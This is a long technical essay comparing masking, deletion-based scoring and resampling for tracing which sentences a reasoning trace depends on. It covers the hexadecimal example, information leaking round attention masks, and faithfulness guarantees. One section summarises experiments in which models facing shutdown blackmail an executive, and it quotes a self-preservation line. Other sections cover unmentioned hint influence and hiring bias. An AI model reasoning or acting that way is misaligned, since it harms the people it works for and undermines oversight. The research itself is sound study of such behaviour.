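Masking scores seem to fall with distance. In the legal traces, JeaniceK and colleagues found that sentences depended most on the sentence immediately before them. The evidence that resampling effects fall with distance is weaker. In the page-number trace, sentence 12 raises the probability of a sentence four places later by 0.39 and of one twenty places later by 0.12. But sentence 63 has its largest listed effect, 0.28, on a sentence twelve places later, slightly more than its effect of 0.24 on the next sentence. Bogdan and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations,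 so the examples can't establish a trend either way.

Looking only at pairs one to four sentences apart would deal with the problem if both measures declined gradually with distance. If they drop sharply after a distance of one sentence, as the legal traces suggest for masking, the restriction can make the problem worse.

Suppose both measures are pure noise, except that each is higher for adjacent sentences by two standard deviations of that noise. In a trace of 144 sentences, adjacent pairs make up 1.4% of all pairs but 25% of pairs fewer than five sentences apart. The ordinary correlation between the two measures would then be 0.05 across all pairs and 0.43 among the near pairs, and both correlations would come entirely from the higher values for adjacent sentences.

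This example doesn't match the reported figures, since 0.05 is well below 0.20. A decline that is steep at first and then slow could come closer to both figures. So the rise from 0.20 to 0.34, which seemed to confirm a prediction of the direct-effect account, might also occur if distance were the main cause.

One could separate the explanations by correlating the two measures only among pairs at the same distance, first adjacent pairs, then pairs two apart, and so on. Any correlation that remained couldn't come from distance. The test would need no further runs of the model, because both matrices already exist.

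When Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with resampling, they excluded sentences up to four apart to avoid measuring mere proximity. They report no such control for distance in their comparison of masking with resampling. They mention exploratory checks on the effects of sentence position, which found nothing that invalidated their findings, but they give no figures.

One of their results does exclude close neighbours. Sentences that receive more attention from the most concentrated heads also tend to have higher masking scores for sentences more than four places later, with a mean correlation of 0.19. This is some evidence that masking detects more than adjacency. But it isn't an independent check, because masking removes attention and so should have a larger effect where there was more attention to remove.

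### The case of hexadecimal 66666

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a single trace, in which the model has to find how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five hexadecimal digits corresponds to four bits, which makes 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model first arrives at 20. In sentence 12 it expresses doubt and considers converting the number or checking for a leading zero. It then converts 66666 to decimal, which gives 419,430 (sentence 32), and calculates that this number needs 19 bits (sentence 41). It points out the conflict, repeats the conversion with the same result, and in sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros explain the difference.

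Bogdan and colleagues highlight five links in the masking matrix:

| Link | Sentences apart | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 → 43 | 31 | Doubt about the 20, with a mention of leading zeros | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." |
| 43 → 65 | 22 | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." | "So, why is there a difference?" |
| 12 → 66 | 54 | Doubt about the 20, with a mention of leading zeros | "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." |
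| 32 → 46 | 14 | 419,424 + 6 = 419,430 | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| 32 → 59 | 27 | 419,424 + 6 = 419,430 | "That seems correct." |

They read the first three as self-correction, in which the model doubts an answer, finds a conflict and resolves it. They read the other two as verification, in which the model computes a value, decides to check it and confirms it.

Resampling the same trace singles out sentence 13, where the model proposes the decimal conversion. The expected accuracy of the continuations had been falling until then, and sentence 13 raises it sharply. None of the five masking links starts there, which fits the distinction between total and direct effects. Choosing the conversion determines much of what follows, but once the model has carried it out, later sentences can use the result without attending to the proposal.

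The objection about distance is also weaker against the five links than against the correlations. Each link is a local maximum, meaning that its cell in the matrix has a higher score than the cells around it. The cells next to 12 → 66 represent pairs of sentences almost exactly as far apart, so distance can't explain why 12 → 66 stands out.

On the other hand, local maxima are common. The published transcript has 74 sentences, which form 2,701 pairs. In a table of random numbers, about one cell in nine exceeds all eight of its neighbours, which would give around 300 local maxima. Real scores vary more smoothly and would have fewer, but still plenty. Bogdan and colleagues show the scores only as shades of red and don't explain why they chose these five. All five span at least 14 sentences, whereas the scores agreed best with resampling for sentences fewer than five apart.

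The transcript best supports the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66, because no sentence between them mentions leading zeros. The model may well have taken the idea from sentence 12, although the shared wording could also raise the score. The link from sentence 12 to sentence 43 is harder to explain. Sentence 43 reports the 19 bits that the model calculated in sentence 41, and sentence 42 already refers back to the rival answer of 20. The text doesn't make clear what sentence 12 adds.

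The verification links also support the case only on a generous reading. Bogdan and colleagues describe sentence 46 as the decision to check the decimal conversion, but the sentence mentions only "my calculations", and the conversion first comes up in sentence 47. Sentence 33 repeats the total of 419,430 and stays visible when sentence 32 is masked, so the score for the link from 32 to 59 can't simply reflect the loss of that number.

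Even after the resolution in sentence 66, the model goes back to multiplying five digits by four bits in sentence 68, and in sentence 71 it writes a question about which answer is correct.

The scores for individual tokens, before averaging, would help with some of these doubts. Masking sentence 12 would support the reading if it made "zeros" much less likely in sentence 66, but not if it mainly changed the probability of "Ah".

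A firmer test would be to write down the expected links before looking at the matrix. Bogdan and colleagues could have done this, because they had asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the earlier sentences that each sentence in their traces depended on. They don't report comparing those lists with the masking scores. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) later made a similar comparison with its own labelled links, on traces from another model, and found that masking predicted those links little better than choosing the nearest steps.

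## The case for deletion models and resampling instead

The masking score compares the model's whole prediction at each token with and without a source sentence, within one finished trace. Both choices have critics. Wei and colleagues would score only the words the model actually wrote, and *Thought Branches* would replace the single trace with many.

### Scoring only the words in the trace

Wei and colleagues want to explain the particular steps that a user sees. For a given target sentence, they ask which earlier text made the model likely to write it. KL divergence doesn't answer this, they argue, because it measures how the whole distribution moved, including the probabilities of words that never appeared in the trace. They measure the drop in the log probability of the target's own tokens:

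$$L(s \to t) = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i \in t} \left[\ln p_i(v_i) - \ln \tilde p_i(v_i)\right]$$

Here $v_i$ is the token that stands at position $i$ in the trace, and the other symbols are the same as before.

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose the target begins with "Wait", a word to which the model gave a probability of only 5%, and that there are three earlier sentences to test:

| Text removed | "So" | "Then" | "Wait" | KL divergence | Drop in log probability of "Wait" |
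|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | | |
| Source A | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Source B | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.61 |
| Source C | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 | −1.39 |

KL divergence ranks A first and B last. But A affects only the choice between "So" and "Then", and the model wrote neither. B made "Wait" five times as likely, so B is more useful for explaining why the model backtracked at this point. C made "Wait" less likely, so its effect on the log probability is negative.

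The log probability score depends on which token happened to be drawn. If the software had drawn "So" from the same baseline distribution, A would have scored 1.70 and B −0.04, even with the same model and earlier text. KL divergence averages over every token the model might have written at that position, so it is a steadier measure of what the prediction depends on.

The choice between log probability and KL divergence hardly matters when the model is almost certain of the next token. If removing a source cuts the token's probability from 0.99 to 0.5, and only one other token is possible, the log probability drops by 0.68 and the KL divergence is 0.64. The scores differ most where the trace could have gone several ways, which are often the places researchers care about.

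### How AttriCoT works

Wei and colleagues build their method, AttriCoT, on this score:

1. Split the question, the trace and the final answer into units.
2. Remove one unit, run the model over the shortened text, and record the average log probability of the tokens in each later unit. Repeat for every unit.
3. In an extended version, also remove randomly chosen pairs of units.
4. For each target, fit a linear model that predicts its log probability from which earlier units are present.

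The linear model is

$$\ln P(t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s < t} \beta_{s,t}\, \mathbb{1}[s \text{ is present}],$$

where the indicator is 1 if unit $s$ is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient $\beta_{s,t}$ is the importance of source $s$ for target $t$.

In the standard version, which skips step 3, fitting the model adds no information. The model has as many coefficients (counting the intercept $\gamma_t$) as distinct observations, so it fits perfectly and each coefficient equals the drop in log probability from removing that unit.

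When pairs of units are also removed, the fitted coefficients are a compromise between the units' separate and joint effects. Suppose removing unit X lowers the target's log probability by 0.5, removing Y lowers it by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 1.2. The separate drops add up to only 0.8, so the least-squares fit gives X a coefficient of 0.7 and Y one of 0.5. Removing pairs can in principle reveal units that stand in for one another, but the extended version tests only as many pairs as there are units. With 100 units, that is about 2% of the 4,950 possible pairs. The extended version doubles the computation and raised the scores on GSM8K by less than 1%.

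The method comes from research on tracing a model's answer to the documents it was given. *ContextCite* (2024) describes removing sets of sources from a document, recording the probability of the original answer, and fitting a linear model in which most coefficients are zero. Because a few sentences usually explain an answer, 32 removals were enough in one example with 98 sentences. A reasoning trace has many targets instead of one answer, but AttriCoT measures every later unit with each removal. Like masking, AttriCoT needs about one pass per source.

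### The comparison with masking

Wei and colleagues compared methods using the deletion test described earlier. They removed a method's top-ranked unit, then its top two, and so on, and plotted the fall in the target's log probability against the share removed. The method's score is the area under this perturbation curve.

They tested three of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on five datasets. For GSM8K, they report that AttriCoT improves on the masking method by up to 15–30% across models. The size of the gain depends heavily on which version of the masking score it is up against. Compared with the logarithmic mean, the gains on the four models work out at 19%, 26%, 28% and 69%. Compared with the plain mean, which did better on this test, they range from 3% to 19%. The other datasets give similar gains over the plain mean, except for the logic puzzles:

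| Dataset | Content | AttriCoT's gain over the plain mean, across four models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3% to 19% |
| MATH500 | Harder mathematics | 10% to 17% |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from 14 fields | 9% to 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level science | 12% to 21% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −0.2% to 4% |

Asking a language model to rank the earlier units worked much worse. On GSM8K, the best prompt for each model reached 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's score.

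These figures don't show that deletion beats masking, because Wei and colleagues implemented the masking method by removing text. Both methods ran the model on the same shortened texts and differed only in what they calculated from its output, so the gains come from using log probability instead of KL divergence. The gains also apply to units larger than sentences, since the researchers split the traces at blank lines and merged neighbouring pieces when there were more than 100.

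The experiment did show one practical advantage of a true attention mask, which is that it leaves every token in place. Deleting text can change how the characters around the cut are split into tokens, for instance by merging a line break with its new neighbour. The researcher then has to work out which positions correspond in the two versions before computing a KL divergence. Wei and colleagues found that the original code often failed at this, and they wrote a new matching procedure.

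### Does the test favour AttriCoT?

AttriCoT ranks first the unit whose removal lowers the target's log probability most, so at the first step another method can tie with it by choosing the same unit but can't beat it. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove more generally that if a method scores each word by removing it, no other method can beat it on tests that remove one word at a time.

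The guarantee no longer holds when the test removes several units together, because their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Zhou and Shah demonstrate this with a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On a test that removes more and more words, ranking the words by single removals scored 0.51, while a random ranking scored 0.22. LIME, which fits a linear model to predictions on altered inputs, scored 0.68, and a direct search for the best ranking scored 0.74. A method built on single removals can therefore lose on this kind of test, so AttriCoT's results at higher removal rates are informative. On ZebraLogic with Qwen3-8B, the KL score was even marginally ahead.

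More fundamentally, the deletion test isn't neutral because it can penalize a method for detecting real influence. In the "Wait" example, KL divergence gives source C a fairly high score because removing C changes the prediction. But removing C makes the target more probable, so the deletion test penalizes any method that ranked C highly, even though C clearly influences what the model writes.

Whether it is a mistake depends on the definition of influence. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) hold in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that if a source influences a model to generate some text, removing the source should make that text less probable. Anyone who accepts this definition should also accept the test and prefer AttriCoT. But the result is not evidence that log probability is better at finding the sentences a reasoning step depends on.

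Zhou and Shah point out that for any scoring method, one can devise a test on which it scores best. They recommend judging methods by whether they help with a further task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their own method this way. They used its scores to cut unimportant passages from the documents supplied with a question, and found that the models' answers improved. Wei and colleagues report no such test for AttriCoT.

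### Cutting attention in a single layer

With the one-layer mask described earlier, Wei and colleagues tried to avoid a full pass for every unit. They tested it on five layers in the upper half of each model. Without extra training, the best layer was the middle one in the Llama-based model, one three quarters of the way up in the two 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the last in the 14-billion-parameter model. In one model the best layer scored 66 and the worst 32. Using ten examples to train the shortcut past the remaining layers raised 12 of the 20 scores but improved the best score for only one model. Even with the best choices, the one-layer mask reached 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's score on GSM8K. That is comparable with prompting, for far less computation, but Wei and colleagues didn't test it on the other datasets.

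Cohen-Wang and colleagues had more success with a different shortcut. They leave attention unchanged and learn from training examples how well each head's attention weights predict the effect of deleting text. For a new example, they only need to combine the attention weights that the model has already computed. The results matched those of methods that perform many deletions for each example. Attention weights predict poorly when averaged over heads, but they seem to contain much of the necessary information if one knows which heads are predictive.

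### One trace is a single draw

AttriCoT and masking are both limited because neither generates new text. In the hexadecimal trace, the model proposes a decimal conversion in sentence 13, which leads to the correct answer. Bogdan and colleagues resampled that sentence and list five alternatives the model wrote, two of which led to the correct answer and three of which didn't. No measurement on the original trace could have revealed the three failures, because the trace doesn't contain them.

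*Thought Branches* builds a general argument on this, calling the study of a single trace "fundamentally inadequate" for interpreting a reasoning model. Researchers can study a single forward pass as a fixed computation because it is deterministic, but a trace results from thousands of random draws, and a link that appears in one trace may be missing from the next. A claim about what causes the model's behaviour is thus a claim about a distribution of traces. Researchers can't write out the whole distribution, but they can sample from it by having the model continue from chosen points.

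The main experiments use a scenario in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm. It also learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 continuations from every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence was the KL divergence between the outcomes with and without it. (This divergence compares what the model finally does, whereas the one in masking compares predictions of single tokens.)

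At first, all types of sentence looked about equally important. One reason is that a model often comes back to an idea after somebody removes it. *Thought Branches* therefore introduces a measure called resilience:

1. Resample from the sentence's position.
2. Search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, resample again from there.
4. Count the rounds until the idea no longer returns.

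The researchers then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea was entirely absent. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after roughly one to four rounds, sooner than any other type. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that set out a plan. If blackmail and restraint were equally likely initially, that would shift the probability of blackmail by two to four percentage points.

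This is good evidence that the stated wish to survive did little to produce the blackmail, though the researchers note that it can't rule out an unstated motive inside the model. Masking couldn't have tested the claim. It can show that later sentences draw on the talk of survival, but the threatening email stays in the text whatever the mask hides.

### Edits, hints and job applications

In another experiment, researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and the like into a trace to see whether these would deter the model from blackmail. Some were handwritten or taken from other models or other traces. *Thought Branches* calls such edits off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written them at that point. For the on-policy alternative, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and chose one with the desired meaning.

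Most off-policy edits had effects close to zero, while some on-policy edits eliminated blackmail. Judging by the surrounding text, the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there after 25% to 28% of off-policy insertions and 11% of on-policy ones.

This matters for masking because a trace with a hidden sentence is also one the model might never have written. But the pattern was different in mathematics, where the model ignored 32% of the on-policy sentences and only 9% of the handwritten ones. The handwritten sentences also changed its plan more often (65% against 55%). The warning about artificial edits is therefore weakest in mathematics, which is where the evidence for masking comes from.

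The researchers also studied influences that a trace never mentions. They gave R1-Distill Qwen-14B, the model in *Thought Anchors*, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. On 40 questions, the hint increased how often the model gave the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the beginning of the trace, and had it finish the trace 100 times. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings.

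The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. Masking or deleting the hint could show which sentences it made more likely, but not how many small effects combine to change the answer. Copying the beginning of the trace measures that combined effect.

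To study hiring decisions, the researchers pooled many traces instead of examining a few closely. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. For one résumé, remarks that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points, while "But the question is whether to interview" raised it by 6.2. Sentences that favoured a candidate tended to appear more often for the group the model favoured, but the correlation was modest (0.25).

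The same study shows that a sentence can be a direct source for the answer without doing much to determine it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but writing that sentence had almost no effect on the outcome, because the earlier text had already settled it. The sentence might well get a high masking score anyway, since the final "no" can draw directly on it.

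### What defenders of masking can reply

The two sides overlap, since Bogdan, Macar and Nanda worked on both papers. They write in their conference slides for *Thought Branches* that methods with and without access to a model's internals converge on the same sentences. That summary is generous given the weak correlation between masking and resampling, but it suggests that they see the methods as complementary.

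Bogdan and colleagues' objection about precision still applies. Resampling measures total effects, so it doesn't show whether a later step uses a sentence directly or only follows from something else the sentence caused.

Resampling also requires the model's behaviour to vary. The résumé study used a model and prompts chosen because the answers varied, and *Thought Anchors* used problems the model solves only some of the time. If a model reaches the same answer in every continuation, resampling gives each sentence zero importance for that answer even if the steps depend closely on one another, whereas masking can still measure those dependencies.

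Resampling also takes far more compute than masking, and the extra rounds that resilience requires add to the difference. *Thought Branches* names compute as the method's main limitation and describes it as better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring. The résumé study limited the compute per trace by drawing only one continuation per sentence, but its results therefore reveal little about any individual sentence. Nguyen and colleagues chose masking to weight every sentence in the traces they used to shrink a model, partly because it doesn't require matching sentences across different texts.

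Resampling results also need careful reading. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested whether any point in a trace gives the model an advantage that it couldn't get by starting again with the same total token budget. It found such a point in only 1 of 178 cases. This is consistent with the finding that some sentences shift the outcome when the model continues from them, but it suggests that few of them are indispensable, since the model can nearly always reach an equally good position by another route.

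The methods answer different questions, which are easiest to compare on a single link. In the hexadecimal trace, sentence 12 mentions leading zeros, and sentence 66 gives them as the reason for the discrepancy:

| Method | Question about sentences 12 and 66 |
|---|---|
| Masking with KL divergence | How much do the model's predictions throughout sentence 66 change if it can't read sentence 12? |
| AttriCoT | How much more probable does sentence 12 make the exact words of sentence 66? |
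| Resampling | How much more often does the model arrive at the idea in sentence 66 if it has written sentence 12? |

Suppose the model would nearly always have considered leading zeros eventually, but in this trace it got the idea from sentence 12. Resampling would then correctly give the link a score near zero, and AttriCoT would correctly give it a high one.

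## Whether information gets round the mask

A masking score measures how much sentence 66 depends on sentence 12 only if the mask keeps the content of sentence 12 away from sentence 66. One objection is that the residual streams at the tokens of the 53 sentences in between may already hold a copy of that content, which sentence 66 could use without attending to sentence 12.

Only attention moves content between positions, so information from sentence 12 can get round the mask if and only if the mask lets some later token attend to that sentence in at least one layer or head.

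### One source, one relay, one target

Take three sentences in which the wording of the middle one gives nothing away:

1. x is 3.
2. Let me continue.
3. So x plus 1 is 4.

A simplified example has one token per sentence and a two-layer model with one attention head per layer. A number at each position represents how much of the first sentence's content the residual stream contains there. This number stays at 1 for the source, which is the first sentence, and starts at 0 for the relay and the target. When one token attends to another, it adds the other's number, multiplied by the attention weight, to its own. The relay gives the source a weight of 0.5, and the target gives 0.2 to the source and 0.4 to the relay. All remaining weight goes to an opening token that has none of the content.

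Without a mask, the relay has 0.5 after the first layer and the target has 0.2. In the second layer, the target receives another 0.2 from the source and 0.2 from the relay (0.4 times 0.5), for a total of 0.6. Two thirds of that came directly from the source and one third came through the relay.

If a mask blocks the target from the source, the softmax raises the target's weights on the relay and the opening token from 0.4 to 0.5 each. The results for different masks are:

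| Mask | Relay after layer 1 | Target after layer 1 | Target after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Partial: all later tokens, layer 2 only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Partial: all later tokens, layer 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the pairwise mask, the target gets the content from the relay one layer after the relay attends to the source. Masking only the second layer doesn't block the content, because both later tokens have already attended to the source in the first, and masking only the first still lets the target attend to the source in the second. Leaving some heads unmasked has the same effect, since one unmasked head can copy the content and any head in a later layer can read the copy.

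Stored keys and values can also let the source's content through. A researcher can safely reuse them for the text before the source. But the stored keys and values for the sentences between the source and the target come from residual streams that already contain the source's content, so reusing those lets it reach the target. In the example, the relay returns to 0.5 and the target to 0.25, even if the researcher intended a full mask. The one-layer shortcut that Wei and colleagues tried has this leak.

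A full mask blocks all information from the source sentence if the model recomputes everything after that sentence. Information can leave the sentence only when a later token attends to it, and the mask prevents every later token from doing so. Masking the sentence therefore amounts to deleting it.

The table also shows that a pairwise mask can understate the direct route's contribution. The target gets 0.4 directly from the source but loses only 0.35 under this mask, because the softmax gives some of the freed attention weight to the relay.

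### Relay tokens in trained models

The weights in this example are invented, so the size of the leak in real models has to be measured by experiment. The small path-finding model that Brinkmann and colleagues trained relied on relays for longer paths. It had six layers and could trace a path back from its goal by at most five steps at the final position. For longer paths, it worked out other stretches at spare positions, such as commas, and merged them at the final position. A simple classifier recovered these stretches from the spare positions with an F1 score of 0.93. When the researchers replaced the residual streams there with ones from another tree, predictions for paths of up to four steps stayed the same, but those for paths longer than five steps became clearly worse. A token's wording is therefore a poor guide to the information it carries, and even a sentence like "Let me continue"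 could be a relay.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, measured a leak in a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, which takes pictures and text. Its input consists of the image tokens, then the request "describe the image", then the description as the model writes it. The researchers had it describe 80 photographs and compared the objects in each description with those in the model's normal description. Because the automatic comparison was imperfect, even a nearly unimpaired model scored only about 0.8.

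| Tokens blocked from the image | Layers masked | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| The description | All | 0.4 |
| The request | All | 0 |
| The description, the request or both | All except 20 to 40 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

When the description's tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, the model could use the image only through the request's tokens. It still identified many of the objects but lost detail. For a photograph of pigeons around a half-eaten bagel, it mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel or a plastic spoon. For another, it described a marine's white cap as black.

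Blocking the request's attention to the image instead still let the description attend to the image directly, but the model replied that it couldn't describe images. This suggests the relay through the request mattered more than the direct route, though the score of zero may exaggerate the difference. The request's tokens may normally carry the information that an image is present, and without it the model may simply have refused.

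The bottom row of the table shows that a partial mask can let information through. With only about a quarter of its layers left unmasked, the model still produced a nearly normal description, even when the mask stopped all non-image tokens from attending to the image in the other layers.

### Leaks in reasoning traces

The closest evidence on reasoning traces comes from *MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on saving memory. It trains models to split their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. Once a summary is complete, no later token can attend to its block. But the software keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block, so later tokens can still get information from the block through the summary's tokens.

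To test whether a summary's keys and values carry information that its wording does not, the researchers recomputed them without access to the summary's block, leaving the wording unchanged. On 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of a model based on Qwen3-8B fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model had trained only with summaries that could attend to their blocks. Even so, the result suggests that the original keys and values held useful information missing from the wording.

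In a further experiment, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a trace and trained a classifier to recover its digits from the keys and values of various summaries. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

| Summary examined | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The one before the passcode | About 10% | About 10% |
| The one for the passcode's block | 65.2% | 71.2% |
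| The next one, which could never attend to that block | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The digits in the bottom row must have travelled through the first summary's states, since its wording had nothing to do with the passcode. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier recovered 10.8% of them from the fourth layer and 26.5% from the last, which makes sense for content that needs at least two attention steps to arrive. In a four-layer toy model, some of the signal survived up to seven blocks later. The classifier's success shows that relays can carry content that isn't needed for the later text, but it doesn't show that the model used the passcode, which was irrelevant to the problem.

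Relays can also be essential. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a model that carries out its intermediate steps in vectors instead of words. The researchers blocked the answer position from attending to those steps and the markers around them, but let it attend to the numbers in the problem. Accuracy fell to 3.8%, so the numbers were of little use without the intermediate results.

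In other cases, information takes so many routes that blocking one has little effect. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies filler, meaningless text before an answer that can help a model calculate. In one setting, filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 42.0% to 50.8%. When the filler tokens couldn't attend to one another, accuracy fell only to 48.1%. Preventing the final stretch of filler from attending to any earlier text didn't eliminate the gain, and no single pathway accounted for all of it.

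In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) explain how information can get round a knockout. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B yes/no questions about images and blocked attention to the question only from the final position, where the model predicts its answer. When the question came after the image, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532. They attribute the modest size of the drop to the final position still being able to attend to punctuation and the closing instruction to answer yes or no, which have already attended to the question. The knockout therefore measures what direct attention to the question adds to the information that arrives indirectly.

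The explanation is sound, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. If yes and no are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and a result of 0.532 on 250 questions is about one standard error above that. The model may therefore have lost nearly all the information it had been getting from the question.

Abhinandan and colleagues also tried a wider mask that included the relays. With the question before the image, blocking the final position from the image lowered accuracy by 0.096, and blocking every position after the question lowered it by 0.204. The larger drop fits the relay account, but a wider mask also disrupts more of the computation. They say that the wider mask "behaves less cleanly" and treat it only as supporting evidence.

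### A proof about the pairwise mask

The distinction between a sentence's wording and its internal states matters in practice to anyone who uses a pairwise mask. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's answer depend on the question only through the written reasoning. They fine-tune the model towards this and stop the answer's tokens from attending to the question, in every layer and head, while the model writes its answer. This is a pairwise mask with the question as the source, the answer as the target and the whole trace in between.

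Their Proposition 4 states what the mask guarantees. Let $z$ be the question, $y$ the answer and $h_X$ the internal states at the trace's positions. Under the mask,

$$p(y \mid z, h_X) = p(y \mid h_X).$$

Once the trace's states are fixed, the question has no further effect on the answer. The proof goes layer by layer. The mask keeps the question's value vectors out of every attention output at an answer position, and no other component moves content between positions. In each layer, an answer token can therefore depend on the question only through the trace's states and the earlier answer tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive answer tokens then gives the result.

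The guarantee is weaker than it may look, because the states in $h_X$ formed while the trace could still attend to the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask doesn't remove what those states already encode. Their own definition of faithful reasoning asks for more:

$$p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the wording of the trace. A full mask, which also blocks the trace's tokens from the question, would guarantee this. Wang and colleagues instead count anything in the trace's states as part of the reasoning. That is a defensible convention, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the visible text accounts for the answer.

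One of their results suggests that the states pass on some information about the question. On StrategyQA, a set of true/false questions, they kept a trace's wording and swapped the question in front of it. Even with the whole question masked from the answer, 65% of the answers changed. Random sampling can't explain this, because two draws from the same true/false distribution differ at most half the time, although outputs that were neither true nor false might account for part of it. Leakage doesn't fully explain it either, since only 23% of answers changed with no mask.

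Wang and colleagues also compared their pairwise mask with deleting the question and recomputing the trace's states, which has nearly the same effect as a full mask. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B was 94.4% accurate with the pairwise mask and 93.8% accurate with deletion. On the harder ARC-Challenge, it was 86.8% accurate with the mask and 85.6% with deletion. Each test had 500 questions, so the differences were three and six answers.

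The extra content in the trace's states had little effect on accuracy on these tasks. But Wang and colleagues had trained the model to answer from a trace without its question, which would shrink the difference between the two versions, and the answer options stayed visible in both.

They found a larger difference when they replaced the trace with dots to see whether the answer relied on it. On ARC-Easy, 64% of answers changed under the mask and 37% changed when the question was deleted. They conclude that the mask makes answers depend more on the reasoning. Oddly, though, the second figure means that 63% of answers stayed the same with both the question and the reasoning gone, presumably because the options alone were often enough to suggest them. So the test doesn't measure reliance on the trace alone.

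### What "direct" means under a full mask

Bogdan and colleagues call the masking score a sentence's "direct causal effect" in their introduction. With a full mask, the effect is direct only in the sense that it doesn't pass through the wording of the sentences in between. It can still pass through their internal states.

With two sentences between the source and the target, information can take four routes: straight to the target, through either sentence alone, or through both in turn. Each additional sentence doubles the number of routes, so the 53 sentences between sentences 12 and 66 of the hexadecimal trace allow about nine quadrillion. A pairwise mask removes only the direct route. A full mask removes every route, so it measures the total effect of the source within a single forward pass.

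Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use "direct" in the other sense. They measure how much one speaker in a conversation influences another by blocking the target message's attention to the source speaker's earlier messages, while all other messages attend to them as usual. They say this isolates the direct flow of information. But they define their measure by a formula that compares the target's log probability with and without the source's content:

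$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(X \mid X^-, Y^-, Z^-) - \log p(X \mid X^-, Z^-)\right].$$

Here $X$ is the target message, and $X^-$, $Y^-$ and $Z^-$ are the earlier messages of the target speaker, the source speaker and everyone else. The second term requires a prediction made without $Y^-$. Under a pairwise mask, the target speaker's own earlier replies have attended to $Y^-$ and can pass on its content, so the estimate will tend to be too low. A full mask would fit the formula better. For essays in which several independent premises support a claim, Goodall and colleagues avoid the problem by removing a premise from the input.

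The full mask seems better for mapping the logic of a trace. If sentence 66 needs an idea that appears only in sentence 12, it depends on sentence 12, whichever tokens carried the idea there. A pairwise mask could miss this dependence because tokens in between also held the idea.

The full mask is too coarse to support claims about mechanism, though. Bogdan and colleagues write that their technique "shows how information flows between these key sentences". It can show that sentence 66 depends on content from sentence 12, but not that any token in sentence 66 attends to sentence 12, because the content might have reached sentence 66 through sentence 13.

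### Content that the later text repeats

A full mask closes every route through internal states but leaves the words. The model wrote all the later sentences with the source in view, so their wording may repeat the source's content or allow the model to work it out. In the example, the result changes if the middle sentence is "So 2x is 6":

| Middle sentence | How the target can get x under a pairwise mask | How the target can get x under a full mask |
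|---|---|---|
| "Let me continue." | From the middle sentence's states | It can't |
| "So 2x is 6." | From those states, or by halving the 6 | By halving the 6 |

With "Let me continue", the model under a full mask has to guess the 4, so the source gets a high score. With "So 2x is 6", it can still predict the 4, and the score may be close to zero, even though the 6 is there only because x was 3. A low score therefore means that the model can predict the target without the source, given everything it wrote afterwards, but the source may still have influenced the target.

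This makes the empty parts of a masking matrix easy to misread, though it isn't a flaw in a test of direct effects. If a trace states a value three times, masking any one statement leaves the other two, so all three may score low for a later sentence that plainly uses the value. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't fully deal with a related problem, where any one of several earlier causes would have been enough to produce a later sentence.

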